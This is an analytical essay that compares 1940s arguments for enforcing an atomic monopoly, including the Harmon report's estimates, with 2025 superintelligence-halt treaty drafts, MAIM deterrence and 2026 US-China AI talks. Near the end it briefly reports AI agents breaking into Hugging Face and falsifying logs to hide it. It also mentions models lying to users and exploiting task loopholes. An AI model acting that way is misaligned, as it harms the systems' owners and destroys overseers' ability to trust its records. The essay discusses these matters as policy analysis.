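In October 1948 the Secretary of Defense asked the Joint Chiefs what an atomic offensive would do to the Soviet war effort. They gave the question to six officers, two from each service, under General Hubert Harmon of the Air Force. *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949), their report of May 1949, assessed the opening phase of the war plan Trojan, in which bombers would attack 70 Soviet cities in about 30 days. The attack required at least 70 atomic bombs, more than the official stockpile of the year before. The officers had to assume that every bomb would reach its target, because the Joint Chiefs had left the chances of delivery to a separate study.

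They first planned to work out what each bomb would do to the factories around it and compare the losses with Soviet output and reserves, but they had too little current information about most of the cities. Instead they examined seven industries they knew more about, such as oil and steel. They also estimated how much of the built-up area of all Soviet cities with more than 50,000 people the bombs would destroy, assuming that factories are mostly where people live. From these two estimates, and an allowance for the disruption that damage in one industry causes in others, they concluded that the Soviet Union would lose 30 to 40 per cent of its industrial capacity.

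The damage would have been very uneven. Harmon and colleagues expected severe damage to 60 to 75 per cent of oil refining and 35 to 50 per cent of raw steel production, but almost none to electricity generation. Mostly unskilled workers could have repaired the railway lines quickly. As many as 2.7 million people would have died, and another 4 million would have been casualties. The officers also calculated, in round numbers, what would happen if some of the bombs did not arrive:

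| Share of bombs delivered | Urban area with at least medium damage | Deaths | Other casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5% | 750,000 | 1 million |
| 50% | 10% | 1.5 million | 2 million |
| 75% | 15% | 2.25 million | 3 million |
| 100% | 20% | 3 million | 4 million |

They thought even a perfect attack would not make the Soviet Union surrender or seriously weaken its leaders' hold on the people. They expected most Soviet citizens to take the bombing as proof that their government's propaganda was true, which would "increase their will to fight". The Joint Chiefs had hoped for nearly the opposite in October 1945, when they approved a report, quoted by Gentile, on making an enemy yield "through terror and disintegration of national morale".

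The conclusion about morale was the least certain part of the study. The officers had read widely and interviewed people who knew the country, but they called the result an informed opinion on a controversial subject, and the Joint Chiefs repeated the warning in a draft letter to the Secretary of Defense. Japan had already lost its navy and most of its empire when it surrendered within days of two atomic bombs, whereas the Soviet Union had recently won a war with Germany despite losing some 27 million people. Germany had also kept up its war production under heavy bombing until 1944. The officers did expect a psychological crisis after the attack, which the West could exploit if its armies moved quickly, but the West had no armies in a position to do so.

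Harmon and his colleagues thought the bomb was the only means of doing serious damage quickly, and wanted the United States to use it early in any war with the Soviet Union. But they were assessing a response to Soviet aggression, and their findings look much worse for anyone who wanted to start a war to stop the Soviet bomb. American planners had reserved some bombs for Soviet atomic installations, but knew too little about the installations to choose targets. Harmon and his colleagues also saw no evidence that the bombs meant for the 70 cities would destroy any significant part of the atomic programme. Three months before the first Soviet test, a fully successful attack would have killed millions of people and probably left most of that programme intact. The Americans would then have had to win the war on the ground and search for what remained.

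### Western Europe and the hidden bombs

Harmon and colleagues expected that the Soviet army could still advance quickly into parts of Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East after the attack, and would weaken only later, as fuel and equipment ran short. Battle counts 175 Soviet divisions and 75 from Eastern European allies in 1948, against fewer than 20 on the Western side. Such counts exaggerate the difference, since the Soviet Union had also sent many soldiers home, but no Western planner thought the armies were close to equal.

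In December 1949 the Joint Chiefs approved a war plan, Offtackle, that accepted these conclusions. According to Holloway, the planners expected the Western allies to lose the continent and try to hold Britain and North Africa, much as in 1942. From there the allies would bomb the Soviet Union, gather their strength and eventually invade Europe again, and campaigns like those of 1944 and 1945 would decide the war. The planners expected something more like a repetition of the Second World War, with French, Dutch and Italian civilians under Soviet occupation for much of it, than the war Russell had described at Westminster School, which he said the West could win fairly quickly if it fought before the Soviet Union had atomic bombs.

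These plans assumed that the Soviet Union would start the war. If the United States had struck first, it would have had the advantage of surprise and could have moved bombers, fuel and perhaps troops to Europe beforehand, though large troop movements would have put surprise at risk. It would also have needed bases in countries that Soviet forces were likely to overrun or bomb, and those countries' governments would have had to agree to a war they had not been forced into.

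After August 1949 an attacker also had to worry about retaliation. In 1950 Time set out the arguments for and against a first strike. The case for it was that American superiority would never be greater, and that the Soviet Union might soon have a couple of hundred bombs, enough to destroy the centres of American industry. But Time pointed out that General Anderson's "A-bomb nests" must have been factories, and that he could not have found the bombs the Soviet Union had already made and hidden, which it put at more than 10 and fewer than 60. It also argued that the Red Army would meanwhile take Western Europe, which would be worth more to the Soviet Union than everything the United States could destroy.

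Time's estimate was probably too high, since at the end of 1949 the Soviet Union had only just produced enough plutonium for its third bomb. It also had poor means of attacking the United States. In August 1950 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would have to send bombers on one-way flights or hide bombs aboard merchant ships. But an American president would have had no way of knowing how many bombs had survived, and London and Paris were much easier to reach than Chicago.

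### How Stalin responded to the monopoly

A threat can work even if the army behind it is weak, as long as the other side doesn't know this. American planners overestimated the stockpile, and Stalin might well have done so too. Whether Russell's ultimatum could have succeeded depends less on the number of bombs than on how Stalin assessed them.

Stalin evidently took the bomb very seriously, since he started a crash programme two weeks after Hiroshima. Holloway, who worked from Soviet archives, finds that the American monopoly made Stalin more cautious about anything that could lead to a major war, but also less willing to compromise, for fear of looking weak.

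Stalin's stubbornness showed as early as September 1945, when the foreign ministers met in London. The Americans hoped the bomb would make the Soviet delegation easier to deal with, but Stalin took a harder line. Secretary of State Byrnes reportedly told Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, that if he did not stop stalling, "I am going to pull an atomic bomb out of my hip pocket". He was presumably joking, but Stalin had resolved not to reward this sort of pressure.

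Soviet commanders also seem to have expected roughly the same war as the Americans did. They strengthened their air defences and reorganised their armies for large offensives. By 1950 they apparently assumed that an American atomic air attack would fail to defeat them while they drove the West out of Europe and the Middle East. Holloway warns that the evidence for this is fragmentary. If this account is right, Stalin had reason to think he could survive the worst the United States could do in the short term.

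Korea gives some support to this reading. Less than four weeks after the Soviet test, the Politburo told the North Korean leader, Kim Il Sung, not to invade the South. Four months later Stalin agreed to help him. Holloway thinks the communist victory in China explains the change better than the Soviet bomb does, since the Soviet Union had hardly any bombs and Stalin knew it. The United States then had well over a hundred. This lead did not stop Stalin from supporting an ally's war, although he took care to keep his own country out of it.

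### What the Berlin blockade shows

In June 1948 the Soviet Union cut the roads, railways and canals to the western sectors of Berlin, where the Americans, British and French had garrisons. Stalin was challenging the only country with atomic bombs over a city deep inside the Soviet zone, where American troops could not have defended themselves for long. His willingness to do so suggested that the monopoly would not make the Soviet Union obedient.

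But Stalin kept the challenge limited. The Western powers supplied the city by air for almost a year, and Soviet forces did not shoot down the transport planes, though they could have. In May 1949 Stalin lifted the blockade in exchange for little more than a meeting of foreign ministers. Fear of atomic war might have restrained him, but so might fear of a conventional war or an expectation that the airlift would fail. The American monopoly did not prevent the blockade, though it may have helped to keep him from escalating it.

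American officials at the time were doubtful too. Dingman writes that in the summer of 1948 they did not think sending B-29s to Europe had contributed directly to settling the crisis. Later, as they forgot the details, they came to believe it had helped. By 1950 many thought atomic weapons could achieve things without war if nobody made an open threat.

Similarly, in 1956 John Foster Dulles claimed that a nuclear warning to China had brought about the Korean War armistice of July 1953. According to Holloway, Russian records suggest that Stalin's death that March was the decisive event. Governments can easily credit their threats when an adversary does what they wanted, because the adversary seldom explains its reasons.

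Berlin is not a direct test of Russell's proposal. The bombers Truman sent were not equipped for atomic bombs, he refused to give the military custody of the weapons, and he left the Soviet government a way to retreat without losing face. Holloway finds that Truman never made an explicit nuclear threat against the Soviet Union, so nobody can say for certain how Stalin would have answered a plain ultimatum. But in Berlin Stalin gave up only a blockade that he had recently begun and could begin again, which was far less than Russell wanted him to give up.

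### Why sovereignty is harder to obtain than restraint

Strategists use the term compellence for threats meant to make someone act rather than deter them from acting. Deterrence is generally easier, because a government can comply by doing nothing and claim it never intended to act. Forcing a government to end a blockade is a mild form of compellence. Russell's demand was about as difficult as compellence can be, because the Soviet government would have had to accept foreign control publicly and permanently.

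Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to give up its uranium before the United States gave up its bombs, so agreeing would have left it less able to resist the next demand. Stalin would have had only an American promise that this ultimatum was the last. Kennan's warning about prestige also applies, but even a ruler who did not care about prestige would have faced this problem.

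The difference can be written down simply. Let t be the chance, in Stalin's view, that the United States will carry out its threat, W what he would lose in the war, D what he would lose directly by complying, and F the further losses he expects because complying leaves him weaker. He has reason to give in only if

t × W > D + F.

Suppose that W is 100 and t is 0.3, so that his expected loss from defiance is 30. If he would lose 10 by lifting a blockade and nothing afterwards, he lifts it. If he would lose 20 directly by accepting international control and another 30 from what may follow, he refuses, and would accept only if he thought the chance of war was above one half. These invented numbers show how the same threat from the same government can succeed in one case and fail in the other.

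Harmon's findings also bear on W. If Stalin expected an atomic attack to leave him in power and his army in Paris, he might have put W at 40 rather than 100, and he would then have refused even if he had been certain that the Americans would carry out their threat. He would also have given his own losses more weight than his country's, and inspection threatened his rule more directly than the deaths of his subjects did.

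A larger stockpile, delivered more reliably, would have raised W, and a few public steps towards war would have raised t, so the threat was not bound to fail. The Office of Net Assessment's study raises the question of why the United States did not impose the Baruch Plan by threatening to destroy one Soviet city after another until Stalin submitted, and compares this threat with the one Japan faced in 1945. Such a threat might conceivably have worked by 1949, with 170 bombs and a president prepared to use them all. But Stalin might not have believed it until he had lost some cities, and by then the threat would have led to the atomic war that Russell, in 1947, thought it would probably avoid.

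### Why the United States never tried

The political scientist George Quester probably wrote the Office of Net Assessment's study, which the Pentagon released with the author's name blacked out. The study came from the University of Maryland, where Quester taught, and its author mentions having written elsewhere on why the United States did not use its monopoly, as Quester had in his book *Nuclear Monopoly*.

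According to the study, the usual explanations for why the United States did not fight a preventive war are incomplete. Americans expected the monopoly to last longer than it did, but even ten years would have been a short time to prepare for such a danger. They had few bombs and weak armies, but they could have built up both. Some said that bombing could not make a country surrender, but Japan had just surrendered. In the study's account, Americans held back mainly because they did not see themselves as people who start wars. They believed that whoever attacks first is in the wrong, and Pearl Harbor had strengthened that belief. To fight a preventive war, Truman would have had to make the Soviet Union appear to be the aggressor.

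The historian Marc Trachtenberg puts more weight on the military balance. In *History and Strategy* he shows that American officials and officers widely discussed preventive war around 1950, and that many of them believed their lead was losing value. In his account, they avoided a confrontation in 1950 and 1951 largely because they felt too weak to fight a general war, and became more willing to risk one as rearmament took effect. If he is right, moral aversion was only part of the reason for their restraint.

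Most of Trachtenberg's evidence comes from after the monopoly had ended, so the two accounts partly cover different years. They are also more compatible than they seem, because moral aversion helps explain why Truman never built a force for attacking the Soviet Union between 1945 and 1949, and the lack of such a force helps explain why officials with fewer scruples did not press him harder. Quester's account explains Anderson less well, since he taught preventive war to officers for years before anyone removed him, while Trachtenberg's explains Truman less well, since he kept rejecting preventive war when he had hundreds of bombs. In the surviving documents, American officials often gave both reasons together, and it is hard to tell which would have been enough alone.

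### What victory would have required

Even if the United States had attacked in 1948 or 1949 and eventually won, it would still have had to keep the Soviet Union from ever building a bomb. Bombing could not have done this, because the Americans did not know where the atomic plants were and Soviet physicists would have remembered how to design a bomb. An occupying force would have had to find the plants and keep watch over the uranium.

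The Soviet Union would probably have been harder to occupy than Japan. Japan was a group of islands whose government had surrendered and told its people to cooperate. The Soviet Union was the largest country in the world, and Harmon's committee expected the bombing to unite most of its people against the United States. If Stalin's government had survived, it would have had a strong incentive to cheat. If it had collapsed, the Americans would have had to govern the country themselves or find Russians willing to do it for them.

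Inspection would then have had to go on indefinitely. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report had cited an estimate of 300 inspectors to guard a single plant in a country that had accepted them by treaty. Inspectors in a defeated Soviet Union would also have had to search for hidden plants, among people whose relatives American bombs had killed, and might have been safe only near a garrison.

Iraq later went through a much smaller version of this. After its defeat in 1991, Saddam Hussein's government had to accept the supervised dismantling of its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes. Some years later it began to obstruct the inspectors. According to the Office of Net Assessment's study, it let them resume work only when an American invasion looked likely. The study argues that the United States should have kept that threat in place in 2003 and let the inspections continue, which seems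 sensible for Iraq. Maintaining such a threat against the Soviet Union would have meant keeping bombers and armies ready to begin another war for decades, in a Europe that the previous one had wrecked.

The United States would also have had to decide whether other countries could have the bomb. Britain tested its own in October 1952. Groves had suggested letting trusted allies keep atomic weapons, but an ally's government can change, and each new nuclear power would have made it harder to explain to the Soviets why they alone could not have the bomb. Forbidding it to everyone would have been fairer, but would have required the United States to threaten Britain too.

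The study's author still somewhat regrets the lost opportunity. He argues that stopping the spread of nuclear weapons at one country would have been easier than stopping it at five or six, because the Soviet bomb made it easier for China, and later others, to get their own. That is probably true of the first few years. But he also thinks Americans were too averse to starting wars to begin even one against the Soviet Union. If he is right, it is hard to believe they would have stayed ready to start another for as long as the ban had to last.

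## Proposals for an enforced halt on superintelligence

In March 2023 an open letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been writing about the dangers of advanced AI for some two decades, declined to sign it. He explained in a Time magazine article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough*, that he thought the letter understated the problem and asked for too little (Yudkowsky 2023). "Shut down all the large GPU clusters," he wrote, in a passage that Futurism quotes, referring to the collections of specialised chips on which companies train AI. He wanted governments to be willing to bomb any such cluster built by a country that had not agreed to the shutdown. He also wanted nuclear-armed allies to accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" if that made large training runs less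 likely.

Others then tried to write the agreement that such a shutdown would need. That November, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) offered a draft that borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. Fuller drafts followed in 2025. In September, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose website carries *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. In November, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Its wording is much the same as that of the website's draft, but it proposes a different governing body.

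### Why the drafters want a halt

Developers train an AI model with an automated process that adjusts billions of numbers until the model performs well. They can't read a goal off those numbers or write one in by hand. Scher and colleagues point out that companies still can't reliably stop their models from lying to users or exploiting loopholes in their tasks, and they expect the hardest problems to appear only once models are so capable that nobody could recover from a mistake.

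The two texts start from different estimates of the danger. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. Scher and colleagues think a 10 per cent chance would be enough to justify a halt. They cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38 per cent put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome at 10 per cent or more, if AI ever outperforms humans at every task. Most respondents put it lower. A government could reject Yudkowsky and Soares's argument and still find a much smaller risk unacceptable.

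### Which training runs they would ban

Both texts define superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for this ability, so both texts presume that anyone who trains a model above the legal limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. Inspectors would not have to prove intent, a requirement the American consultants of 1946 had also wanted to avoid.

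The limits depend on how much arithmetic a training run uses, counted in single operations:

- Below 10²² operations, anyone could train a model without asking.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, the developer would have to report the run first, and inspectors could monitor it or refuse permission.
- Above 10²⁴, nobody could train a model at all, apart from exceptions that the book's draft would allow for uses such as medical technology.
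- For further training of an existing model, the ban would start lower, at 10²³.

Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times what they would allow. People could keep using existing models, but companies could not train better ones by the same means.

### Finding the chips and checking what they do

A limit on computing can be enforced only if the enforcers know where the chips are. The book's proposal would give countries 120 days to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into facilities open to inspectors. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Supervision of new chips would begin at the factory, and any factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making them.

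The cut-off of 16 chips is meant to make illegal training too slow to be worth trying. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them running at full speed would need two years to reach 10²⁴ operations. But they would reach 10²³, the limit for retraining an existing model, in about ten weeks, or five months at half speed, so that limit looks hard to enforce against someone with a small, legal cluster.

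Aaron Scher, the lead author of the MIRI text, discussed the practical difficulties in a talk that August, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025). He thought large data centres would be easy to find, because one H100 chip uses about as much electricity as an average home and a big centre has tens of thousands of them. He thought new chips should also be easy to track, since by his rough guess three factories make nearly all the important components. He was less sure about small data centres. A government could order its citizens to register their chips, but its rivals would have trouble confirming that they had done so.

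Inspectors would also have to distinguish training from inference (running a finished model), which would remain legal. One way would be to slow the connections between groups of chips, because chips that train a model together must constantly exchange large updates, while chips that answer users' questions hardly need to communicate. Scher warned that this would stop working if engineers learned to train models over slow connections. Other methods include measuring power use, repeating a sample of the declared work elsewhere, and building monitoring into the chips. He described all this as early-stage research. Under the book's draft, operators would have to switch off any chips that inspectors could not check.

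### Restricting research

The drafters would also ban much AI research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take a ninth of that in two years, and the 16 chips that now need two years to train it could do so in under three months. A limit on chips alone would have to keep falling until it covered home computers.

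The restricted subjects include better training methods, training spread across many locations, alternatives to machine learning, and faster AI chips. An international office would decide which work to ban and which to allow under supervision. The book's draft would also outlaw teaching, funding or publishing banned research.

To check compliance, officials would interview researchers, place auditors in some organisations and offer asylum to whistleblowers. The book's draft would let officials monitor former AI researchers' "employment status and whereabouts", but Scher and colleagues mention only employment. They estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, few enough to keep track of. But tens of millions of people may have some technical knowledge of AI, and a small group working on an unusual method might need no special hardware. Scher called verification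 of the research ban one of the plan's weak points.

### From sanctions to destroying data centres

If one country suspected another of cheating, the response could escalate as follows:

1. The suspected country has five days to explain itself, and may have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of a formal call for an inspection.
2. The governing council can demand more monitoring, require the country to give up hardware, or call for sanctions.
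3. Other countries restrict trade, freeze assets, refuse visas or appeal to the UN Security Council.
4. As a last resort, they take what the drafters call Protective Actions: sabotaging the project by cyberattack, seizing chips, or destroying AI hardware by military force.

In an emergency, countries could skip the earlier steps. The fourth step applies to countries whether or not they signed, and any member with credible evidence could act without waiting for a vote. The council would review the action only afterwards.

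The drafters limited this force. An attacker would have to state publicly what it was targeting and what would end the attack, and it could not seize territory or overthrow the target country's government. Members would promise not to retaliate against a lawful strike. A country that refused to join would be a likely target, but it would have made no such promise. Under the book's draft, a country could withdraw with a year's notice, but it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and could still be attacked if it tried to build superintelligence.

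Both texts describe these strikes as possibly "pre-emptive" self-defence. Some might be, but bombing a data centre that breaks the limits would be closer to preventive war if it were still years away from producing a superintelligence. The drafters reply that nobody knows how far away the danger is. Scher compared AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog, where it is sensible to brake before seeing the edge.

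The texts differ most over who makes decisions. The book's council has 15 members, including the five permanent members of the Security Council, and takes most decisions by majority vote. Scher and colleagues begin with only the United States and China, which must agree on every decision. Either country could therefore veto an inspection of its own facilities, although the other could still attack those facilities without a vote. Scher and colleagues argue that an agreement has to reflect the balance of power, and they expect both countries to rely heavily on their own spies. Neither text specifies which country would carry out a strike.

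### The authors' case for force, and their precedents

In *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares write that if a country is determined to go ahead, "the use of military force by signatory nations may be required." They call this "not ideal" and want governments to make the threat clear in advance so that no country tests it. But they think that if anything could justify limited military action, or even war if the other side escalates, "saving the human race ought to qualify."

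They expect to need force only rarely, because a leader who understood the danger would not want superintelligence. North Korea built nuclear weapons in defiance of international law but has not used them, since it would not survive the war that followed. On this view, a superintelligence that nobody can control would kill its makers too, so no country would gain by cheating.

The difficult case is a leader who disagrees. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine one who sees a 95 per cent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. If this leader values success at 10 and extinction at −100, going ahead has an expected value of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, which makes it attractive. If there is also an even chance that other countries will destroy the project, an outcome the leader values at −10, the expected value falls to 0.5 × 4.5 − 0.5 × 10 = −2.75, and the threat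 deters the leader.

With these invented numbers, the leader gives up once the chance of an attack exceeds about 31 per cent. A coalition that included the United States, China and Russia could probably convince a small country that the chance was that high. Convincing China or the United States would be much harder, because attacking either would risk nuclear war. The plan therefore depends on both governments accepting the argument for themselves, and the threat of force is mostly useful against other countries.

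As precedents for enforcing a halt, Scher and colleagues cite the UN sanctions on Iran, the Stuxnet computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges in 2010, and Israel's bombing of many Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025, which the United States followed with its own strike nine days later. They also cite the American bombing of Iraq in 1998, after Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors. Yudkowsky and Soares point to the 2025 American strike as evidence that governments already enforce similar rules. In each of these attacks, the attackers were much stronger than the target, which had no nuclear weapons.

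Scher and colleagues caution that a precedent shows a measure is politically possible, not that it would work. Yudkowsky and Soares think the world has managed nuclear weapons fairly well, and that eighty years without superintelligence might be enough. But India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired the bomb despite the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Both drafts note this and treat a single superintelligence as comparable to a mass nuclear exchange, so a ban on it would have to work without a single such failure.

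### Objections to feasibility

Scher and colleagues argue that governments shouldn't wait until the danger is clearer, because nobody can predict when a model will become dangerous, and because a ban gets harder to verify as chips spread and governments build secret facilities. They also designed their limits for a world in which nobody has yet trained a dangerous model. Once somebody has, inspectors would need to control how people run models as well as how they train them.

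That may already be happening. In 2026 nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and falsified logs to try to hide it, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. These agents were not superintelligent, but a ban on new training would not have stopped their makers from running them.

Other critics think the plan is too lenient because it leaves existing chips working. A country that abandoned the agreement could quickly start a large training run, whereas it might need a decade to rebuild if everyone had destroyed their chips and factories. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this risk. Their plan keeps the chips so that people can go on using existing AI, and they hope that good monitoring and a willingness to enforce the rules will be enough.

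Scher and colleagues want an agreement that could last for decades, since leaders could always end it early. Some researchers think a short pause would be enough, because AI systems could soon work out how to make their successors safe. Scher and colleagues don't rule this out, but they call it a gamble, because the systems capable of solving the problem may not be safe enough to trust.

The plan would also give governments new powers to watch researchers and control computing. Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse these powers, but they think the present course is worse because it could leave a handful of people in control of a superintelligence. That comparison holds only if someone can control a superintelligence, which they consider unlikely. Their stronger reply is that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict the publication of nuclear research, although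 far fewer people work in nuclear physics than use AI.

Cost may be the biggest obstacle. Scher noted that when governments agreed to phase out ozone-depleting chemicals, the market for them was worth around $10 billion. Nvidia alone was worth $4 trillion in August 2025. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for a halt does not exist, and propose starting with smaller steps such as sharing information.

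### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

A different proposal needs no treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that self-interest will lead rival states to stop each other from building superintelligence. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

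Hendrycks and colleagues reason that if one country tries to build a superintelligence first, it may lose control of the system, which endangers everyone, or keep control and dominate its rivals. The rivals therefore have good reason to wreck the project, first by secretly corrupting its training runs and, if that fails, by attacking its data centres. If every country knows this, none should try. Hendrycks and colleagues think this standoff, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), already roughly describes the position of the leading AI powers. To keep it stable, they want governments to announce in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

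They write that Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, as an example of what fear of a rising rival can lead people to consider. In public, however, he proposed a conditional threat of war.

| | The book's draft treaty | MIRI's agreement | MAIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is off limits | Training and research above set limits | Much the same | A bid for dominance, as rivals judge it |
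| Who sets the limits | A 15-member council, mostly by majority | The United States and China, by consensus | Each state for itself |
| Who may use force | Any member, with review afterwards | Any member, with review afterwards | Any state able to |
| What states may still do | Use existing AI and train small models | Much the same | Compete in AI, including military AI |

MAIM requires much less of governments, since they need not trust each other or give up the technology. But it is hard to say when a rival has gone too far. Hendrycks and colleagues want countries to keep using AI to strengthen their economies and armed forces, and the same data centre could serve ordinary competition or a bid for dominance. They list setting escalation thresholds among the problems that have no neat solution.

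*Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises another difficulty, which is that if companies learn to protect their projects against cyberattacks and other sabotage, rivals would have only missiles left to threaten them with. The halt proposals have a similar weakness, but it is more serious for MAIM because the United States and China would be threatening each other without having agreed on what either may build. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites several published replies to MAIM, including Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney's "Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work".

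### Calls to slow down without force

Many people who want to slow AI development have not proposed bombing. In October 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until the public strongly supports building it and scientists broadly agree that developers can do so safely. In his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed placing outside evaluators in AI companies, coordination among the companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first of these, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

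Proposals like Amodei's would slow development and let outsiders watch it, but they would not stop it. They involve no military enforcement, which avoids the risk of starting a war over a data centre, but a company or country can refuse to take part. Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcement elsewhere, somebody else might catch up in a couple of years.

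### What governments have agreed

No government has adopted either draft treaty, and the American president has rejected the idea of international controls. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump said the United States opposed and would not allow "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, according to News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). He uses "superintelligence" to mean AI in general, so his rejection covered much more than the systems the drafters want to ban. He also called the technology "almost completely good", with some bad elements that need careful management.

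The United States and China are nevertheless talking. When Xi visited Washington in September, the two governments agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested they might discuss AI agents that nobody can control, and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to terrorists and other private groups. China's foreign ministry welcomed the dialogue but wants the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI, Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* reports.

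The incident channel still needs a lot of work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to share with each other. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September summit's modest results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

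Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the Shenzhen meeting, he said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) adds that Chinese state media quoted Xi speaking more broadly of keeping AI under human control. The agreement covers how armies use AI and would not stop either country from training a more capable model.

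Scher and colleagues would start with confidence-building and transparency, so an incident channel and shared testing methods could count as first steps towards their agreement. But their plan would eventually require the United States and China to let inspectors into their data centres, and the two countries' chip policies are moving them further apart. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the American government restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. China opposed the move, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports, and its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The United States is using its control over chips to stay ahead of China, whereas Scher and colleagues want both countries to use their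 control jointly to stop anyone, themselves included, from moving closer to superintelligence.

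## How closely the halt proposals follow the atomic-age arguments

The two treaty drafts of 2025 most resemble Bertrand Russell's 1947 recommendation to offer every country the same controls and threaten force against any that refused them. They differ much more from von Neumann's reported wish to bomb the Soviet Union at once, because the drafts let a country avoid attack by stopping the prohibited work. The table compares the three positions, with the draft on Yudkowsky and Soares's website and MIRI's agreement combined because they differ mainly over who makes the decisions.

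| | International control backed by Russell's threat (1947) | Attack without an offer | Halt drafts (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The danger | Atomic war once several countries have bombs | A Soviet atomic attack | A superintelligence that nobody can control, whoever builds it |
| The closing window | Before the Soviet Union has the bomb | Before the Soviet Union can hit back hard | Before anyone trains a dangerous model, or can do so with a few chips |
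| The demand | Accept the international authority | None | Stop training and research above set limits, and admit inspectors |
| The threat | War, with atomic bombs if necessary | None, to preserve surprise | Sanctions, then sabotage or military strikes on AI projects |
| Who must obey | Every country, but chiefly the Soviet Union | The Soviet Union | Every country |
| What the enforcer gives up | Its bombs, at the last stage | Nothing | Better AI models of its own, from the start |
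| How anyone checks compliance | The authority runs the dangerous plants and inspects the rest | Spies, more raids or an occupation | Chip registers, inspections, interviews with researchers, and spies |
| How long enforcement lasts | Indefinitely | As long as anyone could rebuild | Perhaps decades, until developers can build superintelligence safely |

Russell would have gone to war with a country for refusing to join a world government. The halt proposals would allow force only against a country that trained AI above the set limits, so a country that stayed out but kept within those limits should be safe. But without inspectors it would have trouble proving this, and other governments could act on what their spies told them. In practice, staying out might be nearly as dangerous as under Russell's plan.

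### The claim that no other choice remains

Advocates in both periods argued for their proposals by ruling out the alternatives. Baruch described a choice between the quick and the dead, Meyer described one between peace and anarchy, and Russell told a school audience that the West could fight early, fight late or submit. Yudkowsky and Soares make this kind of argument in the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and call AI development "a race to suicide".

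In the 1940s these lists left out what governments went on to do, which was to contain and deter the Soviet Union for four decades. The atomic war that so many people expected did not happen. Yudkowsky and Soares cite this as evidence that countries can manage a dangerous technology. It is also evidence that able people can be very confident of a catastrophe and wrong. That is a reason to be wary of anyone who claims to have ruled out every alternative, though it does not refute Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, which depends more on how developers train AI than on how states behave.

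*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, from the RAND Corporation, is one candidate for the missing alternative. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to deter conflict over AI by making its AI industry more resilient without disrupting the industry's progress. The idea comes from the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry during the Cold War.

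Supporters of a halt can fairly reply that deterrence worked on governments, which had cities and lives to lose. A resilient industry might help the United States survive a Chinese breakthrough, but it would do little about an American system that had escaped its makers' control. Anyone who prefers resilience to a halt therefore has to argue that such an escape is unlikely, and the Cold War provides no evidence for that.

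### Whether the authors expect countries to refuse

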